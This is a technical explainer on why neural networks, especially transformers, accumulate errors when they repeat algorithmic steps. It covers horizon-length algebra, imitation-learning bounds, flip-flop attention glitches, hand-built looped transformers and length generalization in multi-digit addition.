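# Compounding execution errors when neural networks carry out iterative algorithms

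## How errors add up when a network repeats a step

An iterative algorithm repeatedly applies the same rule to a state, which is the information passed from one step to the next. The first one most people learn is column addition. To add 478 and 356, we start at the right, where 8 + 6 is 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, and the answer is 834. Every column uses the same rule, and the state is just the carry and the position reached. Long division, sorting a list and finding the shortest route through a network of roads also work this way.

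Ordinary software repeats a step with an error rate too small to matter, but a neural network usually does not. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. The learned step may be right 99.9% of the time, or it may output 0.97 when the correct value is 1. That looks like success for a single step, but a thousand steps in a row can still fail because each one starts from the previous one's output. A network can therefore learn a rule and still be unable to carry it out for long. How long it can do so depends on whether its small errors shrink, persist or grow.

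### One addition, run two ways

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, parts of words, digits), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. To get the tens digit of 478 + 356, the attention weights have to be high on the 7, the 5 and the carry from the units column, and low elsewhere. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that the fixed number of layers limits how many steps a single pass through the network can perform one after another.

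Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, lets the model perform more steps than it could in a single pass. When adding two numbers, for example, the model might write "8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1", then a line for the tens, then one for the hundreds. Each line becomes input for the next pass, so the written carry serves as the state, and the number of steps can grow with the length of the text.

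A rollout is a run in which the network's own output at each step becomes its input at the next. Language models produce text this way, one token at a time, and are therefore called autoregressive. Their basic training instead uses teacher forcing, in which every step starts from the correct previous state. If the network outputs a carry of 0 after the units column when the correct carry is 1, training counts the error but still uses the correct carry for the tens column.

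In a rollout, nothing restores a lost carry. If the network loses the carry from the units column, the tens column comes to 7 + 5 = 12 instead of 13, and the answer is 824 instead of 834. Only the tens digit is wrong, because 12 and 13 both carry a 1 to the hundreds. In 458 + 346, which should give 804, losing that carry makes the tens column come to 9 instead of 10. The hundreds column then gets no carry either, so the answer is 794, with two wrong digits. How far the error spreads depends on the digits being added.

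### When every step has the same chance of success

Suppose each step is right with probability p, whatever happened before. Two steps in a row are right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. To find how long a run the network can complete at a chosen success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake with probability s. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the horizon length is ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and uses s = 0.5 unless otherwise stated. With s = 0.5, the horizon is about 69 steps when p is 0.99, 693 when p is 0.999, and 6,931 when p is 0.9999. When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error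 rate to a tenth makes the run about ten times longer.

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from this. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task a hundred times longer. The required success rate s matters just as much, though. A user who needs 99% of runs to be flawless can run only about 100 steps at a step accuracy of 99.99%.

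Yann LeCun, of New York University and at the time also of Meta, used the same algebra to make a better-known, pessimistic argument in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT (LeCun, 2023). If e is the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, he argued, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With e at 1%, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance of containing no error. LeCun's slide called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he showed it again at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024).

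The argument assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, and that a run never recovers from an error. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun acknowledged that independence is "a very strong assumption". The host then asked whether a model might be drawn toward the truth because the truth is well represented in its training text. LeCun said no, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Miranda (2026) argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, but that whether real systems make errors in the way it requires is an open question. Miranda proposes a way to measure this but reports no measurements.

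### Errors that are not constant or independent

Without the first assumption, the success rate can be higher or lower than p^n predicts. Suppose half of all problems are easy for a network, with a step accuracy of 0.999, and half are hard, with 0.98. The average accuracy is 0.9895, so p^n predicts 12% success after 200 steps. The actual rate is about 42%, because the network still solves most of the easy problems. If the error rate instead starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, only 55% of runs are error-free after 100 steps, compared with 90% if it stays at 0.1%.

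Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that long text decays more slowly than (1 − e)^n. They divide tokens into a few decisive ones, k in number, and a majority that syntax and context make nearly certain, which gives

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If the number of decisive tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, then accuracy decays more slowly than exponentially in n. No fitted curve supports this proposal, and its main supporting figure, that 9% of tokens are decisive, counts against it if that share stays constant. In that case k grows in proportion to n, and the decay is again exponential, only slower. The idea helps even less for iterative algorithms. In column addition, every column is decisive, so the number of decisive steps rises with the length of the sum.

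Measurements on repetitive tasks suggest that accuracy decays faster than exponentially as the task gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of that year on shifting letters along the alphabet, adding long integers and multiplying strings of quantum operators, all without outside tools. None of the 19 curves of accuracy against length fit a constant, independent error rate. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short sequences, then dropped sharply.

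Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. That may be so, but their score counts an answer as wrong from its first error onwards, so later errors caused by the first cannot lower it. The cliff can appear only if the chance of a *first* visible error rises as the task gets longer. Since no step in the letter-shifting task depends on the result of another, something about length itself seems to reduce accuracy. Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open. This effect differs from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes.

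### When a run can recover

To relax the second assumption, let the state be either correct or wrong. A correct state goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong one returns to correct with probability c, the recovery rate. After many steps the two flows balance. If w is the share of wrong states, then e × (1 − w) = c × w, and so

w = e / (e + c)

With an error rate of e = 0.01 and a correction rate of c = 0.2 per step, the long-run share of wrong states, w, is 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%. A run that starts out correct has a 4.3% chance of being wrong after ten steps, and that chance barely changes after twenty. If c is 0, w goes to 1, which is LeCun's case.

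Recovery helps when only the final state counts. With these numbers, the state at step 100 is right 95% of the time, but the chance of a run with no errors is still (1 − e)^n, or about 37% after 100 steps. When every intermediate output is part of the answer, as with the digits of a sum, repairing the state does not correct a wrong digit already written.

Some algorithms correct errors without any help from the network. In column addition, a wrong carry into a column makes the next carry wrong only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens for one in ten pairs of random digits. The carry therefore has a recovery rate of about 0.9 from the algorithm alone. A running total has no such recovery, because a sum that is off by 3 stays off by 3 until another error happens to cancel it.

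Any other recovery has to come from outside the basic step. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that a wrapper around the model could check each step, back up when it finds an error and try again. Miranda's example of a checker is Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Voting among several attempts at the same step instead lowers e, because it acts before an error enters the state.

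Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model samples a new step after each rejection. An error rate of 1% then falls to about 0.1%, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to nearly 690. The chance of an error-free run still falls exponentially with the number of steps, because the errors that the checker misses are permanent.

### States that are numbers

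Right or wrong is too coarse a description when the state is a number. A network that hands its internal activations from one step to the next may represent a carry of 1 as 0.97, and then what matters is the fate of the missing 0.03. A simple model tracks it:

error(t+1) = L × error(t) + d

If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error d, then the error after n steps from an exact state is d × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)). How the error grows depends almost entirely on whether L is below or above 1.

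| L | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 d | 10 d |
| 1 | 10 d | 100 d |
| 1.1 | 16 d | about 138,000 d |

With d at 0.001, the three final errors are 0.01, 0.1 and 138. After ten steps, the largest error is still less than two and a half times the smallest, so a short test can easily miss the difference between a network whose error will stay small and one whose error will soon become very large.

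A step with L below 1 is a contraction, so it brings two nearby states closer together. Old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total error levels off at d/(1 − L). The table assumes the worst case, in which all new errors are in the same direction. This assumption is reasonable for bias, the part of the error that all runs share. Variance, the part that differs from run to run, partly cancels. If the new errors have independent random signs and L is 1, the typical error after 100 steps is 10 d instead of 100 d.

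Yuan and colleagues bound a transformer's error after k composed steps by L^k × ε. They assume that L is greater than 1 and conclude that the error compounds exponentially unless the error per step is extremely small. But the bound is an upper limit, so the actual error may be far lower. L also depends partly on the algorithm. Adding a number to a running total leaves an old error unchanged, so L = 1, while repeated doubling also doubles the error, so L = 2. The classical method for square roots, which averages a guess x with a/x, shrinks errors almost to nothing once the guess is close, so a network that imitates it can be less precise at each step.

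Contraction alone cannot preserve a stored digit, because a step that pulls all states towards each other eventually merges "carry 0" with "carry 1". The step must instead pull 0.97 up to 1 and 0.04 down to 0, keeping the two values apart. Discretization does this by rounding a state to one of a fixed set of values, which removes any error too small to change the rounded value.

Rounding after every step can greatly reduce errors in a running count of whole numbers. If each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the network doesn't round, the noise builds up to a standard deviation of 1 over 100 steps, and about 62% of runs end nearest to the wrong whole number. If the network rounds after every step, an error survives only when a single step is off by more than 0.5, which is five standard deviations. This happens in roughly one in 17,000 runs of 100 steps.

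Chain of thought discretizes intermediate results automatically, because a model that writes the token "1" has written exactly 1, however uncertain the activations behind it were. But an error large enough to cross a rounding threshold produces a wrong discrete state, which the next rounding preserves. Yuan and colleagues locate the difficulty of addition at these thresholds, where a column sum reaches 10 and a small disturbance flips the carry and perhaps the digits after it. Discretization thus turns the problem of drift back into the p^n problem, usually with a p much closer to 1.

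### Training on correct states only

Teacher forcing trains a network only on correct histories. In a rollout, the first mistake produces a kind of history that may never have appeared in training. Whether this hurts depends on the state. A bare carry can only be 0 or 1, and both are familiar from training, so a wrong carry looks the same as a correct one. But an incorrect written line such as "8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 0" never appears in the training examples, so the network was never trained on what to write after it.

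Researchers in imitation learning, who train systems to copy an expert's demonstrations, encountered this problem in robotics and driving. Their simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular measure of error, so the theory from imitation learning also applies to teacher forcing.

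*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the central result on compounding errors in imitation learning. If a learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states on the expert's path, and each step costs at most 1, then the learner's extra cost over a rollout of T steps is at most T²ε. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. After that, it may be in states it never trained on, and it can be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the quadratic bound. If one error did not lead to others, the expected number of errors would be Tε.

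Can it really get that bad? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor trained on correct previous outputs makes this many mistakes on average:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

The same expression describes a single bit that each step should preserve but flips with probability ε. After a flip, every output is wrong until another flip corrects the bit. With ε = 0.001, the expected number of wrong outputs is 4.7 over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000 steps. If errors were independent, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

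The bound becomes linear if the expert could get back on course within a few steps and the learner's error rate is low in the states it visits. Ross and colleagues designed the training method DAgger to achieve this. It runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains again. Providing these answers is tedious for a human driver but easy for an algorithm, because the program that produced the training examples can also compute the right next step from a state with a wrong carry.

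For a decade and more the quadratic bound stood as the standard reason to distrust behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too gloomy for an important class of cases. They measure disagreement over whole runs: the chance that learner and expert differ *anywhere* along the way. With a deterministic expert this chance is the same whether one follows the expert's run or the learner's, since the two coincide up to the first disagreement. The harmful switch from the expert's states to the learner's then costs nothing extra. For a learner trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual one for language models, they prove with high probability

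extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

where R is the largest total cost of a run, |Π| the number of candidate policies, N the number of demonstrations, and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals the length of the run, and the cost grows linearly with length.

Foster and colleagues' linear result does not contradict Ross and Bagnell's, because the two analyses hold different quantities fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error per step and bound the error of the whole rollout. Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations, and a longer demonstration also contains more to learn from. Their linear result requires a model that uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, and a deterministic expert, such as an algorithm. If the expert is random, the number of demonstrations needed can unavoidably grow with the square of the rollout's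 length. Human text is closer to the random case, and Arora and colleagues measured near-quadratic error growth in text continuations of up to 512 tokens from the small language model GPT-2.

Two conditions are harder to satisfy. The candidate policies must include one that matches the expert exactly, and test runs must be as long as the demonstrations. The theorem therefore does not cover length generalization, which is success on instances longer than any in training. Most networks that imitate algorithms perform poorly on these longer instances.

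### Did the network learn the rule?

A network that gives a wrong answer after 500 steps may have learned the right rule and executed each step with an accuracy of 0.999, or it may have learned no rule at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that the p^n argument describes failures to execute an accurate step, whereas some networks never learn one. Researchers have three ways to tell these cases apart, each with its own limitation.

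**Single steps from correct states.** In this test, the network receives the correct digits and carry and computes one column, and this is repeated over many columns. High accuracy here combined with failed rollouts suggests that execution is at fault. However, the test can mislead because a correct history can give away the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. In their example graph, several arms run outwards from a start node and one of them ends at the goal. Only the first move requires finding the right arm. Once the history includes that move, the network only has to look up the next node at each later step.

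If a path-finding task has five arms of five moves each, a network that picks the first move at random and looks up the rest will score 84% on single steps without having learned anything about finding paths. It will reach the goal only 20% of the time. Averages can also hide errors in rare cases, such as a carry that has to pass through a long row of nines. Measuring a low error rate also takes a lot of data. A network that makes no errors in 1,000 single steps may still have an error rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would put its horizon at only about 230 steps.

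If a model still fails on long runs when the prompt states the procedure, a missing procedure is no longer a good explanation. Sinha and colleagues also supply the plan and all the facts, so the model only has to look up numbers and add them. But the model may still fall back on a pattern learned in training, or stop following the instructions as the context grows, and either would look like an execution error. If the model succeeds, it remains unclear whether it could have found the procedure without help. This test can't be run on a small network that takes only digits as input.

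**Inspecting the internal computation.** Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the carry from the network's activations. Because a probe can find information that the network never uses, they can also overwrite the activations that seem to encode a carry of 1 with those for 0, and check that the next digit drops by one. Even a convincing result applies only to the inputs they examined, and the network may use a different mechanism for fifty columns than for five. The result is also weak evidence of reliability, because a network can have a clear carrying circuit in its weights and still fail once in a thousand steps. Only long rollouts will show such failures.

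## Remembering one bit over a long sequence

The carry in column addition is a single bit, which each column sets to 1, sets to 0 or leaves unchanged. Electrical engineers call a component that stores one bit in this way a flip-flop. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) built a test that only requires a neural network to keep track of one such bit.

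Strings in their flip-flop language alternate between instructions and bits. The instructions are w (write), r (read) and i (ignore). A string starts with a write and ends with a read, and the bit after each r must equal the bit after the most recent w. Here is an example with ten tokens:

w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r 1

The first pair stores a 0, and the second leaves it unchanged despite containing a 1. The third pair stores a 1, and the fourth leaves it unchanged, so the correct bit after r is 1. A network that copied either the nearest bit or the first bit written would output 0.

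A small transformer can do this in principle. Liu and colleagues give weights for two layers with one attention head each. (A head is one of the separate lookups that an attention layer performs.) The first layer marks the bits that follow a w, and the second finds the latest marked bit and copies it. Their experiments test whether training finds weights that work as well.

### Rare errors that would not go away

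The training strings had 512 tokens, or 256 instructions, of which about 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. Only the bits after reads counted. Each model trained on 160,000 fresh strings and was then tested on two sets in which situations that were rare in training were common. In the sparse set, 98% of the instructions were ignores, so the last write before a read was often more than 100 instructions back. A gap that long occurs in fewer than 100 of the roughly four million reads in a training run. In the dense set, only 10% of the instructions were ignores, so a string held about 115 writes instead of the usual 26.

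On new strings from the training distribution, almost every transformer answered all 26,508 reads correctly. On the sparse and dense sets, most transformers made some errors, which Liu and colleagues called attention glitches. The errors occurred at both short and long distances, and their number varied with the random seed and even during a single training run.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and passes a fixed-length list of numbers to the next step, with learned gates that control how much of the old list to keep. The stored bit is always one step away, however long ago it was written. The LSTM had 133,000 parameters, compared with the standard transformer's 19 million, and received a twentieth as much training. It made no errors on the rare strings in any of 100 runs, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge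 that recurrent networks might fail at far greater distances.

A glitch in this test need not cause later errors, because the write stays in the text and the transformer can look it up again at the next read. An LSTM that lost the bit would be wrong until the next write. The transformer's chance of error at a single read can, however, grow with the length of the sequence. If the bit is a carry inside a longer computation, later steps also build on the wrong value, which is why Liu and colleagues count any accuracy below 100% as a failure.

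Across 64 combinations of depth, width and number of heads, in transformers with up to about 100 million parameters, the error rate on rare strings had no consistent relation to any of these dimensions. Language models trained on ordinary text benefited more clearly from size. They received the task in English, with "Alice turns the light off" as a write and "Bob eats a banana" as an ignore, and the larger models, up to 20 billion parameters, tended to do best. But they also had to work out the task from one short example, which may account for part of the difference. All of the language models got worse as the text got longer.

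The most effective remedy was training on equal parts ordinary, sparse and dense strings, which left 6 of 25 runs with no detectable errors. Even a perfect score on the 353,875 sparse reads is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of one in 120,000. Training for longer on ordinary strings reduced sparse errors but increased dense ones.

Changes to the training procedure also helped. Dropout, which sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random during training, cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold when it removed half of the input values. A penalty on spread-out attention also reduced these errors, and fixed position signals helped on dense strings. But across more than 10,000 trained transformers, no such change eliminated the glitches.

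### Why attention loses the bit

An attention head gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Since e to any power is above zero, every irrelevant token keeps some weight. If the right token's score is at least g higher than each of the other n − 1 scores, the other tokens together receive at most

(n − 1) × e^(−g)

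For 1,000 tokens and a leak of one in a million, g must be ln(999 × 10^6), or about 20.7. The table shows the worst case, in which every wrong token trails by exactly g.

| Tokens | Weight on wrong tokens when g = 10 | g needed for a leak of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45% | 18.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 20.7 |
| 10,000 | 31% | 23.0 |
| 100,000 | 82% | 25.3 |

The required lead grows slowly with the length of the text, but the lead that a trained network can produce is limited. If the vectors that a head compares have a length of at most 1, every score lies between −σ and σ, where σ depends only on the weights, so the lead g is at most 2σ. Liu and colleagues use this limit to prove that a long enough text always dilutes the attention on the right token.

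It is less clear how many glitches this explains. If the head only has to output one bit, a leak causes no error until the wrong tokens together outweigh the right one, which at 512 tokens requires a lead below about 6.2. Trained heads do spread their attention widely. But a network can also learn to make the ignored bits contribute nothing, whatever their attention weight, so that only the writes dilute one another. That would fit the errors on dense strings, which contain over four times as many writes as the training strings.

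Sharper attention cannot help when the wrong token has the highest score. To find the latest write, a head must use both a token's content and its position. Liu and colleagues analyse a single head that receives each position as a number that increases steadily along the text. The score that position i gives to position j then includes a term proportional to i × j. They prove that the head can work at every length only if the coefficient of this term is zero. In a long enough sequence, a positive coefficient makes the latest tokens outscore an early write, and a negative one makes an old write outscore a newer one.

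Suppose a token's score increases by 20 if it is a write, and the coefficient is 0.00005. In a 500-token text whose only write is the first token, the write scores 20.0 and the last token scores 12.5, so the head attends mostly to the write. In an 834-token text, the last token scores 34.8, and the tokens near the end get almost all the attention weight. A one-layer model that Liu and colleagues trained on 500-token sequences failed in this way on an 834-token sequence. It attended to the correct write at first, but its attention then drifted to recent tokens that contained no information about the bit.

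Multiplying all the scores by ten would shrink a leak, but here it would only widen the wrong token's lead. A leak is an execution error, because the head has picked out the right token but reads it imprecisely. A head with a misleading position term has learned a different rule that matches the flip-flop only at the lengths it trained on.

### Transformers with hand-built weights

If researchers set the weights by hand, the rule is correct by design, and any error comes from execution. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) built a small computer this way in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. It is a looped transformer, which applies the same nine layers repeatedly and carries out one instruction per pass. The instruction, SUBLEQ, subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is zero or less. With unlimited memory, programs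 made only of this instruction can compute anything a computer can.

The state is a table whose columns hold working space, memory and the program, with bits stored as −1 or 1. Attention reads and writes by matching binary addresses. To keep the error of a read below ε in a table of n columns, Giannou and colleagues multiply the attention scores by at least log(n³/ε). For 1,000 columns and an error of one in a million, this factor is 34.5. It is larger than the 20.7 above because the formula bounds the error of the whole table at once.

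The last layer then rounds every noisy bit b, using units called ReLUs that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into 0:

b′ = [ReLU(b + 1 − ε) − ReLU(b + ε) + ReLU(b − ε) − ReLU(b − 1 + ε)] / (1 − 2ε) − 1

With ε at 0.1, a bit that has drifted from 1 to 0.93 is restored to exactly 1, since (1.83 − 1.03 + 0.83 − 0.03)/0.8 − 1 = 1. The formula's graph is a staircase with flat steps at −1, 0 and 1, so it removes any error of up to ε, provided ε is below 0.5. When this discretization is applied on every pass, errors of that size don't accumulate, however long the program is.

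Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, extended this design to 22 operations in eight layers and wrote a compiler for a subset of C. All 111 tests passed, including programs with loops of up to 1,000 steps. Loom multiplies its scores by only 10. An address that differs from the right one in a single bit scores 2 lower before this multiplication, so the right column's final score is at least 20 higher than any other. Among 1,024 columns, the leak is therefore at most about two in a million. The final rounding removes errors of up to 0.1. Doubling the number of columns hardly increases the leak, because it adds one bit to each address and so only one more column at the closest distance.

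A network with correct weights can still make errors if its inputs are unsuitable. Loom has an operation that finds a memory cell by its contents. If two cells contain the same value, the operation returns a blend of their addresses that matches neither one.

In March 2026, Percepta's company blog, *Field Notes*, announced a transformer that executes C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the model's seven layers interpret WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set, and write out every step as text. Earlier text cannot change, so the model reads memory by finding the value most recently stored at an address, as in the flip-flop language. It uses hard-max attention, which copies only from the highest-scoring token, so no attention goes to other tokens.

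Numerical precision still limits such a lookup. A query for address i gives address j a score of 2ij − j². This equals i² − (i − j)², so the correct address always scores highest, but by only 1 over its neighbours. At address 5,000, the highest score is 25 million. Above about 16.8 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent every whole number, so neighbouring addresses can tie. With 64-bit numbers, the lookup works up to addresses in the tens of millions.

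Language models usually run at even lower precision. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, inserted hand-built arithmetic circuits into two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits detect a carry by comparing a total with a threshold such as 79.5, so an error below 0.5 doesn't change the result. Sah proves that with 32-bit numbers the error stays below 0.15 for totals up to 81, the largest product of two digits. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the guarantee holds only for totals up to 28, and near 81 neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart. The circuits did better than this worst case suggests, and the two models scored 99.17% and 100% on 1,200 six-digit problems in bfloat16. With the circuits in 32-bit precision, both scored 100%.

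*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes a system that builds one trained network into another. The system adjusts each layer's width and the number of inputs per neuron so that the inner network's calculations stay exact in the outer network's number format.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like these. In Loom, 99.9% of the weights are zero and the rest take only 27 different values, while training adjusts all the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Giannou and colleagues say that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". When Sah instead fine-tuned the same two language models on 12,800 arithmetic examples, they reached only 42.2% and 61.7%, though the run was short, at 400 steps. Turkcan, however, cites a 2025 proof by Back de Luca and colleagues that two-layer networks can learn binary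 addition and multiplication exactly, so theory does not rule out success. A loop is not always enough either, since Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, point to a construction that also needs extra token positions, a wider state and more attention heads.

### What training finds instead

Researchers often use permutations, or rearrangements of a few objects, to study how trained transformers track a state. The network receives a list of rearrangements and must give the resulting order. Unlike in the flip-flop language, no instruction overwrites the state, so every rearrangement in the list matters.

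*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and found two mechanisms. Some models combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results, and so on. A sequence of 100 needs only seven rounds, which fit into the layers of a single pass. Other models also use parity, which is whether a permutation amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, to rule out half of the possible orders. Both mechanisms appeared across architectures, sizes and starting weights. Neither mechanism updates a state one permutation at a time, so a longer sequence requires more rounds, but the number of layers is fixed.

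Transformers can follow the step-by-step procedure if they write down each state. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that a chain of thought as long as the input lets a transformer recognise any pattern that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Transformers can also learn to do this through training. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), transformers that wrote out every state made no errors on problems like those in training and also did well on some unfamiliar ones. The researchers swapped activations between runs to find the parts of the network responsible. These parts hardly changed from step to step, so the model was applying much the same rule each time, with the written state as its input.

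*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutations into records of programming sessions in which commands rearrange variables and print statements sometimes reveal their values. Seeing the values only occasionally was not enough for transformers to learn to track them. Linear recurrent networks, whose simplified state update makes them faster to train than an LSTM, succeeded if their design allowed state tracking. But they could do worse than nonlinear recurrent networks when the text did not fully reveal some of the moves.

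## Adding numbers longer than those in training

To add two numbers column by column, a network has to keep track of the carry and its current position. The position is easy to track on paper because the digits of each column are stacked. But a network usually receives the sum as a line of text, such as "478+356=", where the two digits of a column are separated. With one token per digit, they are 11 tokens apart for 10-digit numbers and 21 apart for 20-digit numbers. A network that has learned to look 11 tokens back will therefore read the wrong digit in a longer sum.

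A network can fail on a long sum in three ways. It can read the wrong digits, for instance by adding the 7 of 478 to the 3 of 356 instead of the 5. It can mishandle the carry. Or it can stop in the wrong place, usually too early. The standard score doesn't distinguish these errors, since it counts a sum as wrong if any digit is wrong.

### The Neural GPU and long carries

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) reported an early success with binary addition. Its network, the Neural GPU, writes the whole addition problem into a grid of cells as long as the input, then repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours, using the same weights each time. The number of updates equals the length of the input, so longer problems get more steps. The network had about 30,000 parameters and trained on numbers of up to 20 bits. It then added 2,000-bit numbers without error, whereas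 an LSTM with attention solved 73% of 25-bit problems and none with 100 bits.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* that Neural GPUs with over 99% accuracy on random 100-digit sums failed when a carry had to travel through many columns, as in 55,555,555 + 44,444,445 = 100,000,000.

Random tests almost never contain such sums. A column of random digits starts a carry with a probability of 0.45 and passes one on, when its digits add up to 9, with a probability of 0.1. In a 100-digit sum, there are 94 columns where a carry can start and still have six columns to cross. The chance that a sum contains such a carry is about

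94 × 0.45 × 0.1^6 = 0.000042

or 4 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random sums has only a 4% chance of including even one. In binary, half of all columns pass a carry on, but a carry that crosses 20 columns still occurs in only about one in 2,100 random 2,000-bit sums.

Price and colleagues trained a decimal Neural GPU from 1,121 random seeds and measured how many successive carries each network could handle before its error rate passed 50%. The limit was between 7 and 9 carries for 94% of the networks. Another 5.5% could handle at least 33, and the best could handle 112. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts.

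Many of the limits fall between 7 and 9, which suggests that most networks learned to use only about that many previous columns to work out a carry, enough for nearly every random sum. A carry signal that fades as it moves along the grid could also produce such a limit, and these tests do not distinguish between these two explanations. If each column instead lost the carry with some small probability, the limits would probably vary more from network to network. Including 20-digit carries in training usually enabled networks to handle carries of that length, but not carries of 30 digits.

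Larger networks generalized somewhat more often. Across 13 tasks, 41% of the runs with 24 filters (the network's learned update patterns) succeeded on longer inputs, compared with 53% of those with 128 or 256. Clipping the network's internal values at fixed limits, a mild form of discretization, may also have helped. Without it, 45% of the runs with 128 filters succeeded, though a difference this small could be partly due to chance.

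### Helping transformers find the right column

Transformers had more trouble keeping track of their position in the sum. One remedy is a scratchpad, a chain of thought in a fixed format. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write a line after each column. For 29 + 57, the line after the units column contains the digits still to add (2 + 5), the answer so far (6) and the carry (1). The text then contains the whole state, because the remaining digits show the position. After training on sums of up to 8 digits, models with a scratchpad could solve some 9- and 10-digit sums, and larger models solved more. Models without a scratchpad failed completely.

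But the model still has to copy the remaining digits correctly. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a 10.6-million-parameter model on detailed scratchpads for adding numbers of up to 3 digits. Given 4-digit numbers, it dropped a digit and treated the rest as a 3-digit sum. In another experiment, a model trained only on 1-digit and 3-digit numbers could not add 2-digit numbers. Yuan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that transformers cannot generalize to problems with more steps, but later experiments have shown that they sometimes can.

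The leftmost digit of a sum can depend on every digit of the numbers being added. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1,000. A model that writes the answer in the usual order has to work out the whole chain of carries in a single pass to get the first digit. If it writes the answer in reverse, starting with the units, it needs only two digits and a carry for each digit of the answer.

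The model does not have to write the carry down, because it can work it out from the previous column alone, however long the chain of carries. If the two digits in that column add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to 9, there is a carry when the answer digit in that column is 0 and no carry when it is 9.

**Index hints.** Reversal does not help the model find the digits. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained models on sums with the same letter in front of every digit of a column. With the units first, 478 + 356 = 834 becomes

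a8b7c4 + a6b5c3 = a4b3c8

After writing the hint "b", the model can search for the earlier b's and read the digits that follow them, so it matches symbols instead of measuring distances. With reversed digits and hints, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. Without hints, no model did better than chance on sums at least five tokens longer than those in training.

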